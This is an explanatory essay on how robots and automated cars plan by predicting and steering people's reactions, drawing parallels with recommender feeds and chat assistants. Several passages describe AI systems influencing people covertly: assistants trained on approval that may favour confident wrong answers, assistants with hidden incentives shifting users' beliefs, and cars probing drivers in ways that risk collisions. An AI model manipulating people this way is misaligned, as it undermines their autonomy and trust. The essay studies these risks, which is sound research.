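# How automated cars steer the drivers they predict, and what recommender systems and chat assistants share with them

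## What it means for a planner to influence the person it predicts

In influence-aware planning, a machine chooses its actions by treating a person's predicted response as a consequence of what it does. Roboticists developed the method for machines that move among people, and automated cars are the standard case. A car merging into a busy lane gets there sooner if the driver behind it brakes. Whether the driver brakes depends partly on how the car moves, so a car that can predict the driver's reaction can also choose a movement that makes the driver brake. It can do this even if its designers never wrote a rule for pushing in.

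Like that car, recommender systems (the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed) and chat assistants score better when people behave in certain ways, and they have some influence over whether people do. A feed orders posts by how people will probably react to them, and developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of. The car is the easiest of the three to study because it involves one driver, a few seconds and an objective that engineers wrote down in full. Feeds and assistants influence people for much longer, and outsiders rarely know exactly what they optimise.

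### The planner, its objective and its model of the person

The *planner* is the part of a system that picks actions by comparing their predicted results. It needs an *objective*, a formula that scores those results (roboticists usually call the score a reward), and where people are involved it also needs a *human response model*, a function that predicts what a person will do after each action the system might take. Write a for the action, g for the response model and R for the objective, and the whole arrangement fits on one line:

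choose a to maximise R(a, g(a))

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of this formula to describe most existing work on robots that influence people. Here a is a sequence of robot actions, g(a) is the sequence of human actions that the robot expects in response, and R adds up the scores of all the situations the two sequences lead to. The robot chooses only a, but the human actions it expects depend on a, so its search for the a with the highest R is also a search for human reactions that raise R.

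Here is an example with invented numbers. In one of their experiments, Sagheb and colleagues scored a simulated car by the negative of the human driver's speed, minus 10 for a collision. Suppose the driver is doing 30 and the car can either stay in its lane or merge in front. If the planner's response model has the driver continuing at 30 whatever the car does, merging means a crash and scores −40, while staying scores −30, so the car stays in its lane. If the response model instead has the driver braking to 20 when the car merges, merging scores −20, so the car merges, and the driver brakes if the model is right. The objective is the same in both cases, but the response model g changes from a constant to a function of a.

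The result doesn't depend on this objective's explicit mention of the driver's speed. A car scored only on its own progress and on avoiding crashes would also gain from a driver who brakes and opens a gap. Influential behaviours "naturally emerge" from the optimisation, as Sagheb and colleagues put it, whenever the score depends on what the person does and the planner has a model of how to affect it.

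Driving studies differ mostly in their choice of g. One common choice treats the driver as a second optimiser, who sees the car's move and responds in the way that best serves the driver's own goals. The car then has to solve the driver's problem as part of its own. A well-known Berkeley car planned this way in 2016. Another choice gives the driver a hidden strategy, such as aggressive or defensive, that shifts in response to the car. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) combines elements of the two. It uses a leader-follower game, in which one side commits to an action first and the other then responds as well as it can. Because the human's role is unknown, the robot assigns a probability to each role, updates the probabilities as it observes the human, and predicts how its own planned motion might make the human switch roles.

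For a feed, a is the choice of which posts to show and in what order. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the recommender code that X released in 2025. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and a ranking model predicts for each one the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. A weighted sum of those probabilities is the post's base score, so the 15 predictions are g and the weights belong to R. The repository contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore see which reactions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, a newer release also combines 15 predictions in a weighted score, with blocks, mutes and reports among them. Meta describes a similar design for Facebook's feed, where more than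 100 prediction models contribute to a "relevance score". Some of these predict clicks or viewing time, and one uses surveys to predict whether the person will find the post worth their time. R can therefore be more than a count of clicks, though it still depends on what the person does.

A ranker that scores each post by the user's immediate reaction looks only one step ahead, to the next click, and its score doesn't account for what the user will be like next month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could change a user gradually. The paper adds that engineers who keep retraining and tuning a short-sighted system on its results might unintentionally select for the same long-term effects.

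The chat assistant fits the formula least neatly. Here a is an answer and R is a person's approval of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The reward model serves as both g and R, since the predicted approval is the score. The search also happens mostly during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the finished assistant need not compare candidate replies. It's a stretch to call this a planner like a car's, but the incentive remains. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, such training rewards whatever wins the rater's approval, and that a confident tone may win it even for a wrong answer.

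### Actions, beliefs and preferences

A driver who brakes because a car has just moved in front has changed one action. If the same driver learns that such cars cut in and starts braking earlier on later trips, an expectation has changed too. A driver who comes to care less about arriving quickly has undergone a *preference shift*, a change in what the person values or likes. An observer may see the same braking in all three cases.

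*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving planner that separates the first two. It tracks a fast variable, how the driver is currently weighing progress against safety, and a slow one, the driver's impression of the car on a scale from assertive to defensive. In the model, drivers act aggressively if they think the car is defensive and carefully if they think it is assertive. The planner chooses manoeuvres partly for their effect on that impression. Its influence setting mainly rewards keeping the driver unsure whether the car will yield.

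In the simulations, uncertainty appears to make drivers yield more than a reputation for toughness does. Simulated drivers covered about 1,534 units of lane when the car was unpredictable, and about 1,960 when it was predictably accommodating or predictably assertive (less distance means more yielding). But Mun and colleagues had programmed those drivers to turn cautious when uncertain and aggressive when they stayed sure of the car for long enough, so the result partly restates the assumption. Their study with 30 people in a driving simulator is better evidence. Over 20 merges, participants gained more and more ground against the accommodating version, while the influence version held them back. They also trusted the influence version less, giving it a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the accommodating version. These results fit a change in expectations, but the slow variable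 remains a guess. Nobody can observe it in a real driver, so the researchers estimated it by fitting their own model to how people drove.

Research on feeds and assistants makes a similar separation. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) uses separate processes for whether a user likes or dislikes a post, how long the user watches, and how the user's opinion drifts. The opinion affects both reactions and watch time, so a system that changes it also changes later engagement. For chat assistants, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures influence by how much a user's beliefs shift, following an earlier finding that assistants with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term shifts during ordinary advice conversations.

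Preferences are harder to isolate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups preferences, beliefs and emotions as "cognitive state", because all of them affect how a person evaluates what a system does. Preferences are still worth separating, because a person with a new preference has different ends and may judge the system by them. A new belief changes only the information the person uses to pursue the same ends. Whether this difference makes influence on preferences morally worse is a separate question. The planner may not make any of these distinctions. A system that learned its response model from data can come to rely on changes in people's preferences without having a variable that an engineer would recognise as preference.

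### Influence, with or without manipulation

Sagheb and colleagues define influence by a comparison. They start from a policy for the robot and a policy for the person, a policy being a rule that turns what an agent has seen so far into its next action. A new robot policy is influential if it has two effects:

1. The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its original policy.
2. The person follows a different policy from their original one when interacting with it.

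A car that frightens a driver but gains nothing by it fails the first test. Finding a quicker way around a driver fails the second if the driver carries on as before. Influence also requires that each side's actions affect how well the other does, and that the person is willing to respond.

Read strictly, the second condition would exclude the case of a driver who has always braked for merging cars. When an automated car merges and this driver brakes, the driver's rule for what to do hasn't changed; the car has only created the situation in which that rule produces braking. Sagheb and colleagues evidently don't intend to exclude this case, since throughout their paper they call it influence when a merge makes a driver slow down. It therefore seems best to count a change in what the person does during the encounter, as well as a change in the rule behind it.

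The definition doesn't require harm. In Sagheb and colleagues' example, the car merges in front of a speeding driver so that the driver keeps to a safe speed, and both may be better off. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals, and a robot can use that knowledge to help them or to compete with them. The definition doesn't require secrecy either, since a driver could know exactly what the car was doing and still brake in response.

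Manipulation is a narrower and more disputed idea than influence. Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that existing definitions draw on four concepts, and they treated each as a separate question to ask about a system.

The first is whether the system has an *incentive* to influence the person, meaning that it would score better in training if it changed the person's behaviour or state of mind. One way to check is to draw a diagram of what affects what. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through, for example, the person's preferences. The missing weights hinder any such check of X's feed. An incentive alone is also weak evidence of influence, because a system may never learn to act on it.

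Carroll and colleagues use the word *intent* without implying a mind. In their sense, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on an objective. One test they discuss, by their co-author Henry Ashton, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit. For a car with an explicit R and g, one can almost check these conditions by reading the code. The car could have stayed in lane, it has sensors, g predicted the braking, and R went up. The test is much harder to apply to chat assistants, because no one can simply look up what they predict about the user.

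*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. What the person has to be unaware of is less clear, because a driver can see a car edging over without knowing that the car's plan depends on the driver braking. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these concepts to the Act, accepts covertness as a rough proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

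Identifying *harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. The right comparison is hard to choose. People change anyway, often for the better, so their state before they met the system is a poor baseline. "Without the system" is also ambiguous. For a feed, it might mean posts in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Some writers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would be manipulative, even though it is meant to change what students know.

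Most proposals for limiting influence belong to three families. A *counterfactual baseline* measures the system's effect on the person by comparison with an alternative world, such as one without the system. An *induced-change penalty* adds a term to R that penalises moving the person's behaviour or preferences away from a baseline. A *model restriction* changes g by limiting which human responses the system may assume or use in its planning. For example, a recommender might choose posts as if they had no effect on the user's later preferences.

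## Robots that freeze in crowds

A planner whose response model g is constant predicts that people will do the same thing whatever it does, so it treats them as moving obstacles. Early robots that moved among the public planned this way. In the late 1990s a robot called RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, and its successor, MINERVA, did the same job at the Smithsonian in Washington. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used a design that first predicted where people would go and then acted on the prediction.

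Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that this design fails in dense crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a needless detour. They called this the *freezing robot problem*.

### Why better prediction doesn't cure freezing

The most obvious cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will go. A simple predictor assumes that each pedestrian will keep their present speed and direction, apart from some random acceleration, so its possible error grows the further ahead it predicts. In an invented example, a robot that measures a person's velocity to within 0.3 metres per second can forecast their position to within 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after five. In a room with one person per square metre, the areas where people might be quickly overlap and cover the whole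 floor.

Many researchers therefore tried to reduce the uncertainty. Some built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted error artificially small because they expected the robot to replan before the error mattered. Trautman's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), considers the extreme case in which the forecasts are perfect.

His planner scores a path f for the robot by its expected cost:

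J(f) = expected value of c(f, f₁, …, fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n pedestrians, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. With perfect forecasts, the pedestrians' paths are fixed, so there is nothing to average over and the planner can vary only f. Each extra pedestrian rules out some paths and opens up none, so the lowest possible value of c can rise but never fall. With enough people in a fixed area, no free path is left. Uncertain forecasts make this worse, because the planner has to treat each person as taking up more of the floor.

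A robot can freeze even when the room isn't packed. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder towards it leave no gap between them, so the planner sends the robot all the way around the group, even if they would have let it through.

The "perfect" forecasts in this argument are right about where people will walk, but the planner treats them as fixed, whatever the robot does. The argument would not apply to forecasts of how each person would respond to each possible movement of the robot, since f₁ to fₙ would then change with f. The problem comes from leaving the robot's influence out of the prediction, however accurate the rest is.

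People depend on one another in the same way. In *Agent-based simulation of collective cooperation*, Kleinmeier, Köster and Drury (2020) report a controlled experiment on people passing through a dense standing crowd. They note that classic simulation models, in which each walker avoids the others individually, fail when someone like a first-aider has to get through a tightly packed group.

### A joint forecast of robot and crowd

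Trautman considered two ways to include the robot's influence in the forecast. In the first, the planner predicts the pedestrians' paths given the robot's path and assumes that everyone will give way, much as in a leader-follower game with the robot as leader. He rejected this because it assumes the robot fully controls the crowd, and he expected it to produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. He and Krause chose the second, in which the planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths together. They called their model *interacting Gaussian processes*.

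A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over the paths that a walker might take. The planner works as follows:

1. It gives each pedestrian a distribution over future paths that fits the positions observed so far. Recorded tracks of real walkers determine how smooth and direct these paths tend to be.
2. It gives the robot a distribution too, and treats the robot's destination as if it were an observation of the last point on its path.
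3. It draws one path for each pedestrian and one for the robot, which together make up one possible future, and repeats this many times.
4. It gives each possible future a weight, which shrinks when any two paths come too close at the same moment.
5. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable future. The planner then observes everyone again and starts over.

In symbols, the probability of a joint future is proportional to

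ψ × p(f) × p(f₁) × … × p(fₙ)

where ψ is the weight from step 4. It is a product with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment, and each factor is 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²). Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, which Trautman put between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet at a point, about 0.40 if they pass at distance h, and 0.99 at three times that distance. A future in which the robot drives through somebody therefore loses nearly all its probability.

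The assumption that people will make room enters through ψ. Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on and need 0.8 metres of sideways distance to pass. Under a Gaussian distribution, the penalty for leaving the expected path grows with the square of the deviation. The penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 if the robot makes the whole sidestep, but only 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if each moves 0.4 metres. When the forecasts for the robot and the person are equally uncertain, the shared sidestep is more probable, so the robot moves 0.4 metres and relies on the person to move the other 0.4.

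Trautman set h to the closest distance at which two pedestrians passed each other, so the model predicts that people will treat a robot as they treat one another. Nothing the robot has observed about the particular person it meets supports that prediction. Trautman acknowledges that the method works by influence, writing that with cooperation in the model, "we are able to manipulate the responses of the agents".

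He first tried the planner on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich, giving it the same start and destination as a person who had crossed the crowd. Over ten runs, its paths averaged 370 pixels, against 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a planner with separate forecasts. But the people in the video had already made room for a person and couldn't react to a simulated robot, so the test showed only that the model could anticipate an opening someone else had created.

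### The cafeteria experiments

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports a live test of a wheeled robot in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres through the area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the tracks of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Crowds reached about one person per square metre. Diners barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet computer for a face and a sun hat.

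The team completed 488 runs over about three months. If a collision with a person or a wall seemed imminent and neither side was making progress towards avoiding it, an operator stopped the robot and counted the run as unsafe.

| Planner | How it dealt with diners | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | Expected them to walk on regardless of the robot | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Joint forecast, one destination per diner | Expected them to share in avoiding collisions | 89 | 25 (28%) |
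| Joint forecast, several possible destinations | Expected them to share in avoiding collisions | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive | Drove straight ahead, slowing or stopping for them | 80 | 0, by design |
| Human remote control | Left it to the person steering | 85 | 0 |

The reactive planner froze at densities above 0.55 people per square metre and in effect waited for the crowd to thin. The planner with separate forecasts tended to creep along the walls, where the robot's steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions, so many of its unsafe runs came from bad detours rather than from driving straight at diners. Its forecasts of individual diners were better than those of the single-destination joint planner, but it still did worse, as expected from the 2010 argument.

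The totals exaggerate the difference, because the planner with separate forecasts ran more often in the densest crowds. If the joint planners had faced the same mix of crowds and kept their own failure rates at each density, about 42% of runs would have been unsafe with one destination and 32% with several. The better joint planner would then have had about half the unsafe share of the planner with separate forecasts, rather than a third. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners failed consistently. Trautman, who designed the joint planner, was also the operator on every run and decided when a run had become unsafe. He stayed within a few metres of the robot, so diners may have made room partly for him, though this applied to every planner.

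### Freezing in recent research

Researchers haven't solved the freezing problem. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) has a separate category for methods to prevent freezing, with entries from 2020 to 2025. According to *NavThinker* (2026), many systems still train their predictor separately and pass its output to the planner as a fixed input.

Some groups try to reduce freezing without relying on people's help. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians likely to block the robot and steers it away from the area where they would do so. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate. Other groups design planners that take this cooperation into account. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) reports preliminary trials on a Munich campus of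 a planner that works out how pedestrians will avoid collisions as part of solving its own avoidance problem.

Recent field results look encouraging but are hard to compare with those from the cafeteria. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times, often among about ten people, without significant collisions or freezing. For safety, it drove itself only while a supervisor held a handle on top, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, which leaves open whether the methods would work in denser crowds. Papers also differ in what they call dense. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) puts 20 people on 144 square metres, or about 0.14 per square metre, a quarter of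 the density at which the reactive robot stalled.

Automated cars can freeze too. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) considers an automated truck that must change lanes in dense traffic before its exit and will miss it if it is too cautious. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, attribute both freezing and unsafe manoeuvres to designs that separate prediction from planning. Their planner has the car act to find out what kind of driver it is dealing with, then proceed with the merge once more information would add little.

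### The influence of a planner that ignores it

The cafeteria results support the claim that ignoring influence hurts a planner's performance, at least where space is scarce. In the thinnest crowds, none of the planners had an unsafe run. The planner with separate forecasts was also reasonably quick on the runs it finished, mostly because diners happened to leave an opening.

A robot that stops in a passage loses time and also forces people to walk around it. People react to the robot whether it stops or edges forward, but a planner that sets g to a constant leaves their reaction out of the calculation, so it can't compare the trouble each choice would cause them. Trautman and colleagues add that a motionless robot is hard to interpret, since people can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them. Their joint planner kept the robot turning on the spot when its way was blocked. One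 diner moved around with it, always staying in front, in what the team called the "robot dance".

Likewise, any planner whose model stops it from counting on people's reactions no longer searches for useful ones, but it still affects people, and that effect goes unmeasured. The size of the effect in the cafeteria is unknown because the team reported the robot's safety and travel time but not how far diners detoured.

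Those missing figures are relevant to the main objection to joint forecasting, which is that the robot makes only part of the sidestep and leaves the rest to pedestrians who never agreed to help. Some of them may not have seen the robot, and others may be unable to move quickly. *Diffusion Policies* avoids this problem by simulating people who never react to the robot, so it cannot drive aggressively and rely on them to move. The drawback is that the robot learns to move as if nobody will make room for it.

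Trautman replies that observation overrides the assumption of cooperation. If a person keeps walking straight at the robot, the evidence against cooperation builds up, the forecast changes, and the robot goes around them. He reports seeing this happen in the cafeteria. He also argues that people get through crowds by adapting to one another, and on that view a diner has to adapt no more to the robot than to another diner.

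This answers the objection for people who refuse to yield, but less well for those who step aside unwillingly. Their movement looks the same as willing cooperation, so it confirms the forecast. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes some systems that have used the direction of people's faces and bodies to estimate whether they notice or accommodate a robot, but a person can notice a robot, move out of its way and still resent it. The reply also depends on the robot having time to see whether people yield. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in about half a second if a diner didn't move. A car merging at speed has to rely on the other driver yielding much earlier, and a wrong guess can cause a crash.

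## The 2016 Berkeley car that plans through other drivers' reactions

Trautman rejected the leader-follower design for crowds because it assumes that everyone will give way to the robot. Three years after his thesis, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used that design for cars. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that predicts how a nearby driver would respond to each movement it could make, and makes the movement whose predicted response scores best. The car was simulated, and people drove near it with a steering wheel and pedals while viewing the road from above on a screen.

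Sadigh and her colleagues thought automated cars were too timid. Her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes cars that wait for another driver to pass before they change lanes, and that sit at a junction with no way to wave anyone through. Human drivers edge over to see whether someone will let them in. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles never tries this, because it predicts that edging over won't affect what they do. The group argued that a car that accounted for other drivers' reactions would get through traffic more efficiently and communicate better with them.

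### A merge in numbers

Suppose an automated car has to enter a lane in which a driver is approaching, and each outcome carries an invented penalty. The car's penalty is 4 if it waits for the driver to pass. If it cuts in, its penalty is 0 when the driver brakes and 100 when the driver doesn't, because they crash. The driver's penalty is 3 for braking and 100 for a crash.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
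|---|---|---|
| Car waits | Car 4, driver 3 | Car 4, driver 0 |
| Car cuts in | Car 0, driver 3 | Car 100, driver 100 |

A planner that predicts the driver will keep going whatever the car does makes the car wait, because waiting has a penalty of 4 and cutting in has a penalty of 100. The Berkeley planner first calculates the driver's best response to each of the car's options. If the car waits, the driver does best to keep going, and the car's penalty is 4. If the car cuts in, the driver's penalty is 3 for braking and 100 for keeping going, so the driver brakes and the car's penalty is 0. The car therefore cuts in.

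The car's objective does not include the driver's penalty of 3 for braking. The planner uses that number only to predict that the driver will brake, and any number below 100 would give the same prediction. In this example, cutting in happens to give the two of them a lower combined penalty, 3 instead of 4. But if the driver's penalty for braking were 50, the car would still cut in to avoid its own penalty of 4. A designer could add the driver's penalty to the objective. The plan also depends on the prediction being right, since the car's penalty would be 100 instead of the expected 0 if the driver failed to brake.

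### Learning the driver's objective

In the example, the driver's objective is already known, but the Berkeley group had to estimate it. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses records of a person's behaviour to infer the objective they seem to pursue. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given objective and finds behaviour that serves it.

The researchers assumed that a driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features they had chosen by hand:

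- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- speed compared with the speed limit
- how well the car's heading follows the road
- closeness to the other car

The last feature is a bell-shaped penalty around the other car, stretched along its direction of travel, so a gap of a few metres in front of or behind that car is penalised more than the same gap beside it.

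The learning step finds the weights. Nobody drives perfectly by any formula, so the method assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose manoeuvres with a high reward:

probability of a manoeuvre ∝ exp(its total reward)

If a driver slows down behind another car in nine out of ten similar situations and squeezes past in the other, the formula implies that slowing down has a reward about 2.2 higher, since exp(2.2) is about 9. The procedure looks for the weights that make the whole record of driving most probable. Because steering and acceleration vary continuously, there are infinitely many manoeuvres to compare, so the group used a version of the method that needs each recorded manoeuvre to be good only in comparison with similar ones.

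The records came from a single person, who drove in the simulator among automated cars on fixed routes, and the planner used that person's weights for everybody. Those cars never adjusted to the driver, but the planner had to predict how people would react to a car that does. The model assumes that the same weights still apply. For example, a driver who dislikes being close to other cars should brake when one moves in front, regardless of why it moved there.

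### Optimising through the driver's response

Sadigh and her colleagues first modeled the encounter as a game in which each side tries to influence the other and neither knows the other's objective. They dropped this approach partly because solving the game took too much computation, and partly because, as Sadigh puts it, "people do not solve games in everyday tasks". It was also unclear which of the game's possible solutions the planner should expect.

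They simplified it in two steps. First, they assumed that the driver guesses what the car will do next from what it has done so far, and responds as well as possible to that guess. Then they assumed that the guess is always correct. Sadigh defends this by pointing out that the planner looks only a short time ahead, so a driver can work out roughly where the car is going. The driver in the model therefore knows the car's whole short-term plan and never tries to change it.

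With a for the car's actions, h for the driver's actions, D for the driver's learned reward and R for the car's, the planner solves

g(a) = the h that maximises D(a, h)

choose a to maximise R(a, g(a))

The second line is the general formula for planning with a human response model. The leader-follower game adds the first line, which makes the response model the solution to an optimisation problem. The planner has to solve the driver's problem every time it considers a change to its own plan. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of game theory in driving, gives the same formula and identifies this nesting as a source of extra complexity.

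The planner improves a plan gradually, so it needs to know how a small change in a would affect R. There are two routes:

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂h) × (dg/da)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement, and the second is the effect that comes through the driver. For a planner that treats drivers as moving obstacles, dg/da is zero and the second term vanishes. The Berkeley planner calculates dg/da from the fact that the driver is already at the best response, where a small change in h no longer raises D. If the car's plan shifts a little, the driver's response must shift by just enough to make that true again:

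dg/da = −(∂²D/∂a∂h) ÷ (∂²D/∂h²)

In the real planner a and h are sequences of steering and acceleration commands, so matrices take the place of these single numbers. A one-dimensional case with an invented reward shows the effect. Let a be how far the car moves across into the driver's lane and h how hard the driver brakes, and let

D = −h² − (a − h)²

The first term, h², is the discomfort of braking, and the second, (a − h)², is the danger that remains if the driver doesn't brake enough to make room. The formula gives dg/da = ½, so the driver brakes half a unit for every unit the car moves across. Suppose the car's reward is a − (a − h)², its progress minus the same danger. If the planner assumes that the driver won't react, the best a is 0.5. If it accounts for the driver's braking, the best a is 2, four times as far across. The driver's discomfort is then sixteen times as great, but the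 car's reward doesn't include it.

Like Trautman's robot, the car carries out only the first step of its plan before planning again, which limits how long it relies on any one prediction. The thesis describes the whole calculation as close to real time.

### Manoeuvres that no one programmed

The best-known results are three manoeuvres that the optimiser found without being given rules for them. The car merged in front of a driver, who then slowed down. It blocked two lanes, so a driver behind it moved to the third. At a crossing where it and another car had both stopped, it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first.

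The driver's learned reward includes a penalty for being close to another car. When the automated car backs up, it reduces that penalty for a driver who sets off, so setting off becomes the driver's best response. Sadigh and colleagues did not model communication, though a person at the wheel may well take the movement as a polite invitation.

This behaviour was only partly unplanned. In the user study, the researchers chose the effect they wanted on the driver and added a term for it to the car's ordinary reward. To slow drivers down, for example, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed. The optimiser then computed how to produce that effect.

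Sadigh and colleagues also showed a case without such a term, on a poster comparing two plans for a lane change. The car merges behind the other driver when its planner treats that driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead, relying on the driver to brake, when the planner predicts the driver's response. This case is closer to the merge in the table, where slowing the driver is only a means of getting into the lane.

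Ten people took part in the study, eight men and two women, all with at least two years' driving experience. Each drove against a car with its ordinary reward and against a car with the added term.

| Effect that the added term asked for | What the car did | Difference from the ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes slower | Merged in front | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Position shifted as intended, F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
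| Driver crosses first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

F and χ² compare the differences between conditions with what chance would produce. All three values are far higher than chance would explain, with p below 0.0001. Real drivers moved in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver, which followed the model exactly.

The study is good evidence that a car can push drivers towards a chosen behaviour using a crude model of them. It's weaker as evidence about drivers in general, because the large statistics come from many measurements of ten people, none of whom could be hurt. The comparison also didn't test whether such cars are more efficient, since it varied what the car was rewarded for and measured what the driver did. A longer journal article that extends the 2016 work, *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (Sadigh, Landolfi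 and colleagues, 2018), does report that the car was more efficient when it planned for how the driver would respond to it than when it treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

The claim that the car is more communicative has less evidence to support it. The researchers recorded speeds, positions and who crossed first. A driver who sets off when a car backs up may have understood the move as a signal, or may just have seen that the way was clear.

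### Probing a driver to learn their style

Using one set of weights for all drivers is a serious weakness when some are looking at their phones. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the group's second paper that year, addressed this by having the car take actions that affect the driver and learn from the reaction. The 2018 article combined the methods of both 2016 papers.

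The merge example shows why this can help. Suppose one driver in ten is distracted and won't brake. Cutting in now has an expected penalty of 10, so waiting, at 4, is better. Now suppose the car can first edge towards the lane for a penalty of 1, and that only an attentive driver slows down in response. Nine times in ten the car then cuts in safely, for a total penalty of 1. Otherwise it backs off and waits, for a total of 5. The average is 1.4, well below the 4 for simply waiting.

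Working out the value of information in this way is too hard when positions, speeds and future reactions all vary continuously. The Berkeley planner instead gets a bonus for becoming less uncertain. It keeps a probability that the driver is attentive and updates it after each reaction, according to how well the attentive and distracted models would have predicted that reaction. The reward becomes

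λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + ordinary reward

where λ sets how much the information is worth. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 1 bit when the two kinds of driver are equally probable and about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%. A nudge that takes the estimate from the first state to the second earns a bonus of 0.53λ. Since the two kinds of driver have to react differently for the car to learn anything, the planner looks for movements that an attentive driver would react to and a distracted one would not.

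In the simulator, the car found three such movements: nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into a crossing. The researchers tested them with eight people aged 21 to 26, who were told to watch the road in some trials and play a game on a phone in others. Across all conditions, the car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Its estimates for both were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. It responded to distracted drivers by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply, or backing out of the crossing.

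The researchers modeled the distracted driver by taking the model of the attentive driver and lowering the weight on avoiding collisions by hand. In the experiment, the car faced exactly the two types of driver it was built to tell apart. Real drivers don't fit these types as neatly, and a cautious driver on a phone might look much like a bold one watching the road.

Probing also gives the car a new reason to influence drivers. In the ordinary merge, the driver's braking is useful because it opens a gap. With the information bonus, a reaction can be worth causing even if the car doesn't need the gap, and attentive drivers have to put up with the test too. The test is most dangerous with the inattentive drivers it is meant to detect, since they may run into a car that brakes to check whether they are watching the road. The bonus is weighed against an ordinary reward that penalises collisions,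 but Sadigh reports that this reward was sometimes inadequate in the experiments, where the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle in some cases and even collided with it.

Sadigh and colleagues also acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether drivers would accept being probed, and that they assumed a driver's style stays fixed throughout the encounter. A defensive driver might, however, turn aggressive after a car nudges toward them.

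Some probes also help the other driver. In one simulation, a car could not yet tell whether the driver beside it was going to merge into its lane, so it slowed down and moved slightly away. A driver who wanted to merge would use the extra room to start, showing the car that they intended to merge. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a car that only watched, although the car's reward did not include helping other drivers.

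### Which of the two is the leader

In the merge table, the car cuts in because the planner assumes that the car commits first. If the driver is instead visibly committed to keeping their speed, the car must choose between waiting, with a penalty of 4, and crashing, with a penalty of 100. It therefore waits, and the driver incurs no penalty.

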